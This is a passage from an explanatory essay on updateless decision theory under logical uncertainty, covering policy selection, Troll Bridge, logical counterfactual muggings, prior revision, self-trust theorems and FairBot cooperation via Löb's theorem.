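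This depends on *m* being well below *k*, because the predictor must be able to repeat the early stage, including the search through the list of policies. If the predictor ran for fewer than *m* steps, the agent could work out the forecast before choosing a policy, and would take both boxes.

### XOR blackmail

The opposite danger arises in a problem called XOR blackmail, where the agent may credit itself with influence it doesn't have. A reliable predictor learns whether the agent is about to suffer a rare disaster. It sends a letter asking for money if exactly one of two things is true: the disaster will happen, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. An evidential reasoner who receives the letter pays, because paying would mean there is no disaster.

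But a policy of paying doesn't make the disaster any less likely. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening and costs $1,000,000, and the payment requested in the letter is $1,000. An agent that would refuse gets the letter only when there is a disaster, and loses $10,000 on average. An agent that would pay gets the letter only when there isn't one, which is 99% of the time, so it loses $10,990 on average. Policy selection compares these two figures before the letter arrives and chooses to refuse. For this to work, the predictor has to examine a simulated agent that has seen the letter, since otherwise it couldn't tell how the agent would respond.

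### How early is early enough

Demski calls policy selection a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f. If f grows too fast, the agent learns the prediction before it has chosen a policy. If f grows too slowly, the agent's early beliefs remain chaotic for a very long time. With the logarithm to base 2, an agent reaches a first stage of 100 steps only when it faces problem number 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. With the square root, it gets there by problem 10,000, but at that point any predictor that runs for fewer than 100 steps is too early for it. (Wagers on a mathematical fact have the same trade-off, because the agent must choose its policy before it can compute the fact.)

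The agent may even need to be ignorant of its own existence. In another of Demski's examples, a creator builds an agent only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent dislikes planting flowers but would rather plant them than never exist. Early on, it should choose to plant them, because that choice gets it created. But if its early beliefs already include sensory data, or axioms about itself, it can infer that it exists and has nothing to gain by planting. A slower f doesn't help if the agent has this information from the start.

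Stuart Armstrong suggested that the agent could look for such problems at the beginning and decide what to do as soon as it finds one. Demski answered that the inductor's initial beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognise them. Armstrong also suggested committing in advance to ignore a particular fact. Demski accepted this for special cases, but didn't think that facts divide neatly into those an agent should use and those it should ignore. A policy is more flexible because it can specify how to respond to each fact.

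The available policies are also hard to describe at the early stage. Ideally, a policy would specify an act for every set of beliefs the agent might have at step *n*. But a statement listing all of those beliefs is much longer than any statement the early market has a price for. *Predictable Exploration* proposes making the policy depend only on a few important beliefs, but gives no method for choosing them. In unpublished work that Demski and colleagues describe, Sam Eisenstat extends an inductor's probabilities to these very long statements, so that later beliefs can serve as observations. This deals with the length problem, but the extended probabilities must also be sensible. Demski and Martín Soto constructed an updateless theory with extra conditions of this kind in 2023, and Demski and colleagues consider it "not a very good one".

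### A still earlier stage

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, asked whether the agent could use an even earlier stage to decide how to use the early one. The agent would run the inductor for f(f(*n*)) steps and use the resulting beliefs to decide how to choose a policy from its beliefs at step f(*n*). That policy would then choose an action based on Pₙ. If f is the base-2 logarithm and *n* is 1,048,576, the stages would come at steps 4, 20 and 1,048,576.

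In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considered a series of stages in which the agent decides how to decide how to decide. This might help it deal with opponents who try to influence which policy it learns to use. But someone still has to say which stage is the earliest that should have any power, and adding an earlier stage only raises the same question again.

Soto made a similar objection to Ngo's proposal. Each added stage gives the agent more protection against learning something too soon, but it also gives power to even less reasonable beliefs. The designer still has to decide how fast f should grow. Soto also argued that the problem has no general solution. The early market is chaotic because it has taken in too little information, but if it takes in too much, the agent loses influence. The agent could know in advance which information to take in only if it had already thought about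 that information or had been lucky in its starting beliefs.

No single f can work everywhere, because for any f that keeps growing, there could be a predictor that always runs for slightly fewer steps than f(*n*) and so makes its forecast before the agent has chosen a policy. An f could still work well against the predictors an agent is likely to meet, and Soto accepted that some choices would do better than others in practice. Demski replied to Ngo that it would be better to follow human intuitions about what to ignore. An AI that ignores too much could hand control to beings that people don't believe exist, while one that ignores too little could miss opportunities to cooperate.

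### The locked-in policy

Once the agent has chosen a policy, it has to keep that policy for the problem, even if later thought reveals a better one. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggests that a clever program could avoid some of the harm. If it found that another program of similar speed would do better, it could use the inductor to predict what that program would do, and do the same. But the early stage is not guaranteed to choose a program clever enough to do this. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without wanting to rewrite itself, and doubted that policy selection would lead to one.

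Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) proposes that an agent should slowly update the beliefs it uses to choose policies. At any time, the agent follows the policy that looks best according to the beliefs it had at some earlier time, and that earlier time keeps moving forward. Demski imagines an agent that at first assigns a 50% chance to ending up in a world ruled by lizards, who reward agents for never having been updateless on Earth. If it always judged policies by its original beliefs, it could keep trying to please the lizards after learning that it lives on Earth, but with slow updating it would eventually stop.

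The objection is that such an agent has a reason to freeze its current beliefs, because, judged by those beliefs, any further updating will lead to worse policies. Demski replied that this assumes the current beliefs deserve that much trust, and that nobody had yet proved that a fully updateless agent would choose not to modify itself either. Demski and colleagues have since given a short proof of this for UDT 1.1, assuming that payoffs depend only on how a policy behaves. The proof doesn't cover agents with logical uncertainty, so it doesn't settle the dispute for policy selectors.

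### Troll Bridge

Choosing f well doesn't help with a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, which for a policy selector means exploration. The agent gets 5 for staying on the near side, 0 for crossing while exploring, and 10 for crossing because it looks best. It should cross whenever it isn't exploring.

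*Troll Bridge* credits the main results to Eisenstat. The argument that a policy selector will refuse to cross applies Löb's theorem to the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets 0".

1. Suppose the inductor has a proof of *X* by step *m*.
2. If *m* is large enough for its beliefs to respect such proofs, it expects 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, so the best policy is to stay.
3. If the agent nevertheless crosses, it must be exploring.
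4. The troll then blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0, so *X* is true.

This shows that if *X* is provable by step *m*, then *X* is true. The agent can follow the same reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *X*. After that, it crosses only when it explores. The troll blows up the bridge each time, which seems to confirm that crossing is a bad idea.

The agent may have crossed safely thousands of times before it finds the proof. A slower-growing f delays the discovery but doesn't prevent it. If the proof takes 100 steps to find and f is the base-2 logarithm, the agent won't find it until about problem 10³⁰. Only an f that eventually stopped growing could keep the agent from ever finding the proof, but then its early beliefs would never improve.

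A commenter on the post thought the agent's reasoning was sane. In the original version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent, and the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is a good idea. That would require it to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it is right to stay away. Demski agrees that an agent that relies only on proofs can't safely cross, but thinks it is wrong about what would happen if it crossed. Similarly, a chess player has to work out where a move leads before calling it insane. If the player assumes from the start that only a madman would make the move, and would then play the rest of the game badly, the player might reject a good move.

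The mistake is clearer in a version with probabilities. Crossing safely has a utility of 10, staying has a utility of 0, and the agent can be almost sure that its logic is consistent. It still refuses to cross, even if being blown up has a utility of only -0.000001. The proof has made it certain that crossing would end badly, so it doesn't weigh a small risk against a large gain. Demski compares the agent to an evidential reasoner who gives up smoking in the smoking lesion problem. Both avoid an act because it would be a sign that something was wrong with them.

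Christiano doubted that the argument works for logical inductors and suggested considering a trader that has 90% of the market's initial wealth and trades to make the agent cross. Demski replied that if prices jump to $1 as soon as a proof appears, the proof will ruin this trader at once. If prices instead move quickly towards $1 without jumping there, the argument might fail, although Demski would have been surprised if it did. Demski had only sketched the argument and agreed that it needed checking.

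This suggests that the agent could cross if its beliefs followed proofs less strictly. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* mentions this option but aims for an agent that crosses while fully accepting whatever it has proved. Such an agent could use a separate account of what each act would lead to, as a causal reasoner does, so that proving "if I cross, I get 0" would not settle what would happen if it crossed. That requires a theory of logical suppositions, which nobody has yet.

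Giving up exploration isn't a good solution either, because the agent could keep a false belief about an option it never tries. Safeguards such as "playing chicken with the universe" have the same problem, since a troll can punish the agent if it crosses because of the safeguard. An agent that learns only from experience and ignores proofs can get across if it starts out confident enough that the bridge is safe.

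## How much mathematics should a decision ignore?

A policy selector judges its policies by the beliefs it held at an early step, so its designer has to decide how much mathematics those beliefs should contain. The choice matters most when the predictor uses a logical coin, a mathematical fact that the agent does not know at first and that takes the place of a coin toss. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin toss in the counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The predictor announces that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid in the even case.

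Suppose the agent's early beliefs gave probability *p* to an even digit. Judged by those beliefs, the policy of paying is worth

$10,000(1 − *p*) − $100*p*,

which is positive as long as *p* is below 100/101, or about 99%. If the early beliefs gave even odds, paying is worth $4,950. If they already included the digit, paying just loses $100.

Slepnev concluded from this in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* that an agent that never wants to change its own way of deciding seems to need a fixed set of early mathematical beliefs. The uncomfortable consequence is that such an agent must keep paying even when the answer has become as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4.

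### What the predictor has to imagine

When the digit is odd, the predictor has to work out what the agent would have done if the digit had been even. It can't just run the agent, because the agent might compute the digit and find that it is odd. Nesov's predictor instead finds the part of the agent's program that computes the digit, replaces the result with an even one, and runs the edited program. An agent that pays only when the digit is odd refuses in the edited version, so it doesn't get the $10,000.

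A commenter asked what the agent would do if 0 were odd, and argued that such questions have no objective answer because the result depends on how the predictor edits the code. An agent that knew the editing method could rewrite itself to get the reward. Nesov thought this case differed only in degree from the case of a distant digit. An agent's knowledge of a distant digit comes from one small part of its program and is easy to edit, while its knowledge that 1 is odd would be hard to edit because it affects almost everything the agent does with numbers.

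The predictor could avoid the edit by asking what the agent would do if someone *told* it that the digit was even. That question has a definite answer, which the predictor can find by running the agent on that input. But as a commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* pointed out, the method fails if the agent checks the digit and discovers the lie.

### Which tests may count

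Demski asked in *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) what an agent should do if the logical coin is whether a large number is prime. Many quick tests give evidence about whether a number is prime without settling the question, and it is unclear how many of them the agent may use.

Suppose the predictor names a random-looking 300-digit number. It asks for $100 if the number is not prime, and pays $10,000 if the number is prime and the agent would have paid if it were not. The number is not prime, but its smallest prime factor is very large. The table shows the expected value of paying under different early beliefs.

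| What the early beliefs include | Probability that the number is prime | Expected value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about primes | 1/2 | $4,950 |
| How common primes are among numbers of this size | about 1/690 | −$85 |
| The above, and that the number is odd | about 1/345 | −$71 |
| The above, and that it has no factor below 1,000 | about 1/56 | $80 |
| The result of a conclusive test | 0 | −$100 |

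As the early beliefs improve, the best policy changes from paying to refusing, back to paying, and finally to refusing again. Demski wants the agent to be ignorant enough to pay, but not so ignorant that it misunderstands the wager and does something random. Demski sees no clear line between these two levels of ignorance.

How the predictor chose the number also matters. If it searches for complicated statements that it knows will cost the agent money, the agent should refuse to pay, even if each statement looks like an even bet. If it picks costly and rewarding statements equally often, a policy of paying does well on average, and the agent might pay even when it can see at once that this statement will cost it money.

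One commenter suggested judging the wager from the predictor's state of ignorance instead of the agent's. Demski replied that this would make the agent accept bad deals. It might give up $10 in the real world for $1 million in a world it had always considered very unlikely, just because the predictor had once thought that world likely.

### Who gets the benefit

These difficulties affect only some of the cases in which an agent does better by deciding early. In Agent Simulates Predictor, an agent that ignores the simulation and takes one box gets the million itself. Demski calls such cases "all-upside". In the counterfactual mugging, an agent that pays gets nothing back. Only a version of the agent in the other branch benefits, and the paying agent no longer believes this version exists. Demski calls these cases "mixed-upside".

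A commenter objected that in both cases the benefit goes to a different possible self. The two-boxer facing an empty box doesn't get the million either. By taking one box, it would make its own situation impossible, whereas an agent that pays in the mugging still exists afterwards, $100 poorer. Demski agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. In an all-upside case, the commitment rules out some possible worlds in a way that is certainly an improvement, while in a mixed-upside case it is a gamble.

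The early beliefs therefore need to contain much less in an all-upside case. If they include the fact that the predictor can follow the agent's choice, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000, whatever else they include, because no probability like *p* can reverse the order. Demski suggested one method that handles all-upside cases perfectly and another that gives weaker guarantees for the rest, but later reported no significant progress from dividing the problem this way.

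Another commenter thought that studying all-upside cases alone was a waste of time. They argued that before the toss, even an agent that would later refuse to pay wants to commit itself to paying, so an agent that can modify itself would not keep a theory under which it refuses. Demski answered that stability under self-modification may be incompatible with logical uncertainty, and that it was still unclear what being updateless should mean for an agent uncertain about mathematics.

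### Knowing that a coin is hard

In the comments on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Slepnev studied the problem with two programs, an agent and a predictor. The agent searches short proofs, and the predictor searches medium-length ones, which are long enough to retrace everything the agent does. Finding out how the coin fell takes a long proof. The coin counts as "true" if it fell on the side where the predictor asks for money. The payoffs are as follows.

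- The agent loses $100 if the coin is true and it pays.
- It gets $10,000 if the coin is false and there is a medium-length proof that "if the coin is true, the agent pays".
- Otherwise it gets nothing.

The agent looks for short proofs of what each choice would yield if the coin were true and if it were false. It adds the two amounts and makes the choice with the highest total. It easily proves that the total for paying is $10,000 − $100 = $9,900.

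Refusing could beat this only if the predictor rewarded refusers too, which would require a medium-length proof that the agent pays if the coin is true. But if the agent refuses, a medium-length proof shows that it refuses. Together, these would give a medium-length proof that the coin is false. Settling the coin takes a long proof, so no such proof exists, and the agent pays.

Slepnev then pointed out a flaw. Someone outside the program knows that the coin is hard to compute, but the agent doesn't. As far as the agent can prove, there might be a medium-length proof that the coin is false. "If the coin is true, the agent pays" would then be provable whatever the agent does, and the predictor would reward every agent. To rule this out, the agent would have to prove that medium-length proofs never lead to a contradiction, which it can't do with short proofs. It pays only because it can't work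 out what would happen if it refused. Slepnev concluded that an agent too weak to compute a coin is also too weak to prove that the coin is hard.

Demski replied that the agent doesn't need a proof. A logical inductor could guess that a coin is hard from experience with similar problems, or from cryptographers' assumptions about which problems are hard. If it can't tell, it is right to allow that the predictor might solve the coin.

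A rough guess would be enough with these payoffs. Suppose the agent gives the coin even odds and assigns probability *e* that a false coin has a medium-length proof. Paying is worth $4,950 on average and refusing is worth $5,000*e*, so the agent should pay unless *e* is above 99%. Slepnev accepted that an inductor might quickly become confident that a coin was hard. The agent could then use policy selection, with the usual risk that its early beliefs are poor.

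### Directing a stronger self

Garrabrant argued that ignoring mathematical facts is harder than ignoring observations because of who has to make the plan. In the standard models of updateless agents, the agent knows all of logic from the start and learns only from its senses. Since it will never become more capable, it can write a complete table of what to do after each observation, and its later selves just look up the answer.

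An agent that learns mathematics becomes more capable over time. Its early self can't write a table that covers everything it might later prove, so it has to choose a complicated program and let that program decide. This hands control to a more powerful agent that the early self doesn't understand. Garrabrant compared this to a person trying to direct a more powerful AI. To never disagree with its earlier self, the agent needs a single set of instructions that governs it throughout. The instructions must be simple enough for the weak early self to follow, and the powerful later self must still carry them out.

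Adding mathematical results to the table doesn't solve this. With 20 yes-or-no observations, there are already about a million situations to plan for. To plan well, the agent also needs to compute how its act in each situation would affect its payoff in each of the others, which means about a trillion numbers. The results affect its choice just as an observation would. If it adds them to the table, the table grows, and filling it in requires still more computation.

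### An inductor that knows too much

Garrabrant also described a failed attempt to build an agent with the right kind of mathematical ignorance. It used a universal inductor, a logical inductor that is given no theorems and whose prices obey the laws of probability at every step. It has no information about which mathematical axioms are true, so it seemed suitable for choosing policies before learning any mathematics.

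But an agent can be uncertain about the axioms without being uncertain about the results of computations. A universal inductor favours simple patterns, and a short program can generate the digits of pi. A sequence that matches pi for a long time and then differs needs a longer description. After seeing enough early digits, a sufficiently advanced inductor therefore predicts the later ones, even if nobody has taught it any arithmetic.

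*Doubts about Updatelessness* (2018) analyzes this inductor when the logical coin is a distant digit of a sequence it has learned. The predictor pays $2 on one result if the agent would have given up $1 on the other. Suppose the inductor gives 99% probability to the true digit. If that digit triggers the reward, paying is worth 0.99 × $2 − 0.01 × $1 = $1.97, so the inductor adopts that policy. If the true digit triggers the request for money, paying is worth 0.01 × $2 − 0.99 × $1 = −$0.97, so it refuses. It gets $2 in the first case and loses nothing in the second, for an average of $1 if the two are equally common. An agent that always paid would average $0.50.

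This success depends on the predictor imagining a different digit without changing the inductor's beliefs about it. A more thorough predictor would change those beliefs too, but the inductor's traders compute the digits in many different ways. Some encrypt their calculations, and others report an error if they detect tampering. To make the false digit consistent with all these calculations, the predictor would have to change more and more of mathematics.

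If the predictor changes only the calculations it recognises, it can treat two agents differently even though both know the true digit. It might miss the calculations inside one inductor, predict that this inductor would still pay, and reward it. It might alter the calculations inside another, predict that this one would refuse, and give it nothing. The post concludes that this version of the mugging is unfair because the payoff depends on the details of how an agent thinks.

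### Following the predictor's assumptions

The same post partly answers the question about primality tests. An agent should use any information the predictor holds fixed when imagining the other result. Suppose a first bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second bit matches it 75% of the time. The predictor pays $2 if the second bit is 1, provided the agent would have given up $1 if that bit had been 0.

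If the agent ignores the first bit and always pays, it makes ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50 on average. If it looks at the first bit and pays only when that bit is 1, it makes ½ × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625. Looking is better, but only if the predictor keeps the first bit the same when it imagines a different second bit. If the predictor imagines the first bit changing too, the agent should choose its policy before looking.

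Demski and colleagues use a similar example with a biased coin. The agent sees some practice tosses, and then the predictor tosses the coin again. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, the predictor pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. If the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after those same practice tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias and pay when the probability of heads is below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw and pay.

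For the 300-digit number, if the predictor imagines a prime of the same size, the agent can take into account that the number has no small factors, since any such prime has none either. The agent should ignore the final test because the predictor imagines its result changing. This approach is more principled than picking an arbitrary step, but the agent has to know how the predictor reasons about impossible cases, and finding out may take a lot of thought.

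The proof in *Doubts about Updatelessness* also uses ordinary probability and doesn't strictly apply to logical inductors. Demski and colleagues want an agent with logical uncertainty to behave as if it had updated whenever its choice in one branch has a negligible effect on the probabilities and payoffs of other branches. They don't yet know how to ensure this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent is only thinking.

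### Soto's trade-off and Yudkowsky's reply

Soto argued in 2024 that the conflict is a fundamental feature of agents that both learn and interact with predictors. An agent that might face a mugging on the trillionth digit of pi, for example, has a reason not to let its choices depend on that digit. But knowing the digit could improve the agent's understanding of mathematics, and so help it in situations it can't foresee. The same is true of any other fact it might learn.

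Soto argued that learning everything and then deciding which facts to use only moves the problem to that later decision. If the agent's way of deciding depends on all the facts, they have already influenced its choice, and if it doesn't depend on them, the agent is following a rule it chose without knowing them.

The conflict would disappear if the agent knew exactly when each fact would matter. For example, if the digit could be useful only in answering a quiz host's question, the agent could commit to computing it for the quiz and then forgetting it. If the digit could do harm only in one mugging, the agent could commit to paying there and use the digit everywhere else. But agents usually can't list the situations they will face, or even the facts they might learn. Soto thought agents might still find useful patterns, such as areas of thought that are usually safe to explore.

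Yudkowsky objected that being updateless doesn't mean avoiding information. An updateless agent responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so it can know the digit and still pay. It needs to stay ignorant only if another agent would punish it just for knowing, and Yudkowsky thought the punisher would lose by doing so.

Soto agreed, and said that the talk of agents being "scared" of information had been a caricature. The real choice is whether to let a future action depend on a given fact, and in what way. More dependence lets the agent respond better in some situations but lets others exploit it in some. The agent has to choose by its early beliefs, and no rule works for all beliefs. Agents with different early beliefs may therefore choose policies that clash. (This can lead to commitment races, in which each agent tries to bind itself first.)

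Yudkowsky is right about an agent whose past self already had a sensible opinion about what to do in every case. But by Garrabrant's argument, an agent still learning mathematics has no such past self. The agent can safely learn the digit once it has a good policy for the mugging, but it needs some mathematics to find that policy, and it can't be sure in advance which results will change its mind about paying.

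Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would remove the difficulty. A more capable agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Reaching a good agreement with other agents may be more like playing against a copy, because better reasoning helps agents find ways to exploit each other as well as ways to cooperate.

### Updating only on computations

One reader of Soto's post proposed a simple compromise in which the agent updates on everything it computes but not on what it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. It would pay in the ordinary mugging but refuse in the logical one. The reader was willing to accept the loss from refusing because they expected logical muggings to be rare, and thought an agent that foresaw one could commit in advance to paying.

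Soto objected that it is hard to separate observations from computations, a point associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine. For example, an agent might look up the digit of pi in a book or calculate it. Under the compromise, it would pay in the first case and refuse in the second, although it learns the same fact both times. The reader answered that an agent has a definite channel for observations, so anything it works out internally counts as a computation. That makes the rule precise, but it doesn't explain why the two cases should differ. Soto also objected that the agent would have to bind itself before it had thought much, so it might make a bad commitment.

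More seriously, the rule also fails in an all-upside case. Drescher's agent in Agent Simulates Predictor follows this rule and fails to get the million.

### Revising the prior

Another compromise is to keep the early beliefs but let the agent correct them. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) is about agents that have never thought of some possibility, as opposed to having given it a low probability. When such an agent thinks of a new possibility, it asks what probabilities it should have assigned at the start had it known of it. It then follows the policy that would have been best by those revised beliefs. It doesn't update on its other evidence, so it can still pay in a counterfactual mugging.

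The post illustrates this with a game of Chicken. Alice expects the other driver to predict her choice and swerve if she is going to drive straight. She then sees the other driver going straight, and realises for the first time that some reckless drivers go straight whatever they predict. Suppose she gets 3 if only the other driver swerves, 1 if only she swerves, and 0 if they crash. If her revised prior gives probability *c* to the other driver being reckless, a policy of always driving straight has an expected payoff of 3(1 − *c*). A policy of swerving when the other driver goes straight has a payoff of 1, because an ordinary driver who predicts it will go straight too. She should therefore swerve if *c* is above two thirds.

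An ordinary driver can exploit this by going straight on purpose, so that Alice thinks of the reckless type and swerves. The post shows that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best under its revised beliefs and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. It argues for following that policy, since an agent that ignored the new possibility would crash into drivers who really are reckless. The post leaves open how to extend the idea to logical uncertainty, and therefore which primality tests may count.

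*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, which proposes updating the prior slowly, gives another reason not to keep it forever. Suppose the predictor returns every week to ask for another $100 on the basis of the same digit of pi. If the digit had gone the other way, it would have paid $10,000 every week. A fully updateless agent that accepts the first offer accepts all of them, because each is as good as the first by its original beliefs. It will have paid $10,400 after two years and will keep paying forever, whereas an agent that slowly updates its prior eventually stops.

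A defender of full updatelessness can say that the large reward in the other branch gives the agent a good reason to keep paying. Demski again replies that the prior may not deserve that much trust. Suppose an AI's designers have narrowed human beliefs down to two candidate priors, and acting on an even mixture of them would be disastrous judged by the correct one. They would want the AI to find out which is correct and update on the answer. Demski thinks people are in a similar position with their own priors.

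Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) turns this into a more definite proposal, in which the hypotheses in the prior bargain with each other. If they can't agree, the agent acts as if it had updated. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback.

In a single mugging on a digit of pi, paying would lose $100 and gain nothing under the "even" hypothesis, so there is no bargain and the agent refuses. If there is also a second mugging with the roles reversed, paying in both gains $10,000 and loses $100 under each hypothesis, a net gain of $9,900, so the agent pays. The method works badly when two hypotheses rank policies in exactly opposite orders, because any policy that is better under one is worse under the other. The agent then has no reason to prefer such a policy, even if it is better under all the other hypotheses.

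### Agents that would keep their own procedure

Whether an agent should revise its prior depends partly on whether a fully updateless agent would be stable. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues say that an agent trusts its later self if it would choose not to modify that self. Their short proof for UDT 1.1 involves little trust, because UDT 1.1 makes only one decision, the choice of a whole policy. A more realistic agent has to trust later choices it can't yet predict.

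They therefore also study UDT 1.0, which chooses one act at a time. Their first theorem about it assumes that the agent never gets stuck with acts that look best separately but are bad in combination. They consider this too strong, since it amounts to assuming that the agent believes its own decisions are good. A further theorem requires the agent to reason about its own procedure. Suppose the agent could rewire itself now to do *b* in some later situation. The argument that it gains nothing by this has the following steps.

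1. Rewiring itself is worth the same as making the same outward movements now without rewiring, and later doing *b* anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary act now and any act later.
3. The agent expects that if its later self picks the act belonging to the best combination, the result will be at least as good as that combination.
4. It is certain that the act its later self will judge best is the same act.
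5. It knows that its later self will choose whatever it judges best, so it can reach the same value with an ordinary act now.

The third step requires the agent to know or overestimate how good its later act will be, even if it doesn't know which act it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The theorem also allows each modification to change only one later choice. Most importantly, the agent must reason accurately about its own expectations, which is hard under logical uncertainty. The results therefore give some support to the idea that an updateless agent would keep its procedure, but they don't support it for an agent that has to decide how much mathematics to ignore.

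Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), the follow-up paper *Communication & Trust* (2025) no longer treats self-modification as a special act that always works. Instead, it allows any act to have some chance of disrupting the agent's later reasoning. Demski calls this an incremental improvement. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) replaces the third step with a weaker assumption that allows errors, provided they shrink on average as the agent learns, but it still limits each modification to changing one choice.

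How to choose the prior is still an open question. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski calls the need for a prior a "real cost" of updateless decision theory. One example is having to decide which mathematical truths the prior should include. The essay suggests making the prior part of the agent's changing state, so that the agent can revise it. It also allows an agent to refuse the counterfactual mugging because it cares only about the real world. For such an agent, learning how the coin fell is part of learning what it values, so it has no reason to make sacrifices for the other branch.

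## The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs that examine each other

In Newcomb's problem, only the predictor has to understand the other side. When two programs read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, each is both agent and predictor. Each must think enough to verify what the other will do but stay simple enough for the other to verify it, so cooperation can fail if either program thinks too little or too much.

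Suppose a strong program can simulate a weak one, and the weak one cooperates only if a short analysis shows that the strong one will cooperate. With the payoffs given earlier, the strong program gets 1 more by defecting whatever the simulation shows: 3 instead of 2 if the weak program cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the weak program defects. The strong program therefore defects. As in Agent Simulates Predictor, the weak program can predict this without knowing the simulation's result, so it defects too and both get 1.

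The strong program would do better to cooperate predictably, even if the weak one makes mistakes. Suppose the weak program judges correctly 95% of the time. Defecting is worth 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1, and cooperating is worth 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Cooperating only if the simulation shows the weak program cooperating would be worth 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95, if the weak program judged this rule just as accurately. But the rule is harder to judge, because the strong program's action depends on the weak program's action, which depends on the strong program's.

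### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Programs can avoid this circularity by cooperating only with exact copies of themselves. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described such a program in the 1980s, and later writers call it CliqueBot. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player would gain by submitting a different program. The other player's CliqueBot would defect against it, and the player who switched would get at most 1 instead of 2. Comparing code takes very little computation, but two CliqueBots that differ by a single space defect against each other.

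In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects. It can also cooperate with programs whose code is very different from its own. Löb's theorem explains why two FairBots cooperate even though each must first prove that the other will.

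Let *X* be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The theorem applies if Peano arithmetic proves "if *X* is provable, then *X* is true". The argument that it does has the following steps.

1. Suppose *X* has a proof.
2. That proof can be extended into a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, and into another that the second does.
3. Each FairBot searches every proof, so it finds the one about its opponent and cooperates.
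4. So *X* is true.

This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem Peano arithmetic proves *X*, and both FairBots find the proof they are searching for. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Slepnev.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *X* is true". Suppose *S* is provable. Peano arithmetic can then prove both *S* and that *S* is provable, which together give a proof of *X*. By the theorem's assumption, *X* is then true. So if *S* is provable, *X* is true, which is equivalent to *S*. Peano arithmetic has therefore proved *S*, and *X* follows.

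A programmer might want to change FairBot so that it defects once it has proved that its opponent will cooperate. Against an ordinary FairBot, the changed program would never find that proof, because the ordinary FairBot cooperates only with a program it can prove will cooperate, and the changed program defects whenever it finds its proof. If the changed program also defects when it finds no proof, it gets 1, whereas the original would have got 2.

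The two FairBots don't need the same axioms to cooperate. One could add to Peano arithmetic the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and the other could add the axiom that it is inconsistent. Both can still find the proof of cooperation that uses only the axioms they share.

### How long the search must be

A real program has to stop searching at some point. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*, Andrew Critch pointed out that the ordinary version of Löb's theorem doesn't cover a FairBot that stops at, say, proofs of 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. Such a program can prove that it would cooperate if a proof within that limit existed. But the theorem requires showing that the program would cooperate if a proof of any length existed, and a proof beyond the limit would have no effect on it.

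Critch (2016) closed this gap with a version of the theorem for bounded searches. Let *X*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose the system proves that, for every *k* above some point, *X*(*k*) is true if it has a proof of at most *k* symbols. Then *X*(*k*) has such a proof for every large enough *k*. When *X*(*k*) is the statement that two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate, the theorem implies that they cooperate whenever *k* is large enough.

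A larger limit helps because the proof grows much more slowly than the limit. The proof has to include *k*, but raising *k* from a million to a billion adds only three digits each time the number appears. A FairBot is certain to defect if its limit is shorter than the sentence "my opponent cooperates with me" written out in full, because a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves.

Two FairBots with limits that are too small therefore get 1 each. One large limit doesn't help if the other is too small. The FairBot with the small limit defects, so its opponent finds no proof of cooperation, however long it searches, and defects too. Critch reports in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4* that FairBots with any two limits above some threshold cooperate, even if the limits differ, provided each gets a small extra allowance for the length of its opponent's code. The one with the larger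 limit could discover more about its opponent, but FairBot only searches for a proof of cooperation.

Nobody knows how high the threshold is. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved the bounded results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Critch had assumed that a system can verify one of its own proofs in a number of symbols proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead proved a polynomial bound of degree 16, which is enough because the argument only applies it to proofs far shorter than *k*. Their result still shows only that a threshold exists, so a designer can't tell from it whether a million symbols is enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit threshold as an open problem, and suggests starting with a weak proof system and recording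 the smallest *k* at which two given programs cooperate.

### Cooperation that depends on a failed search

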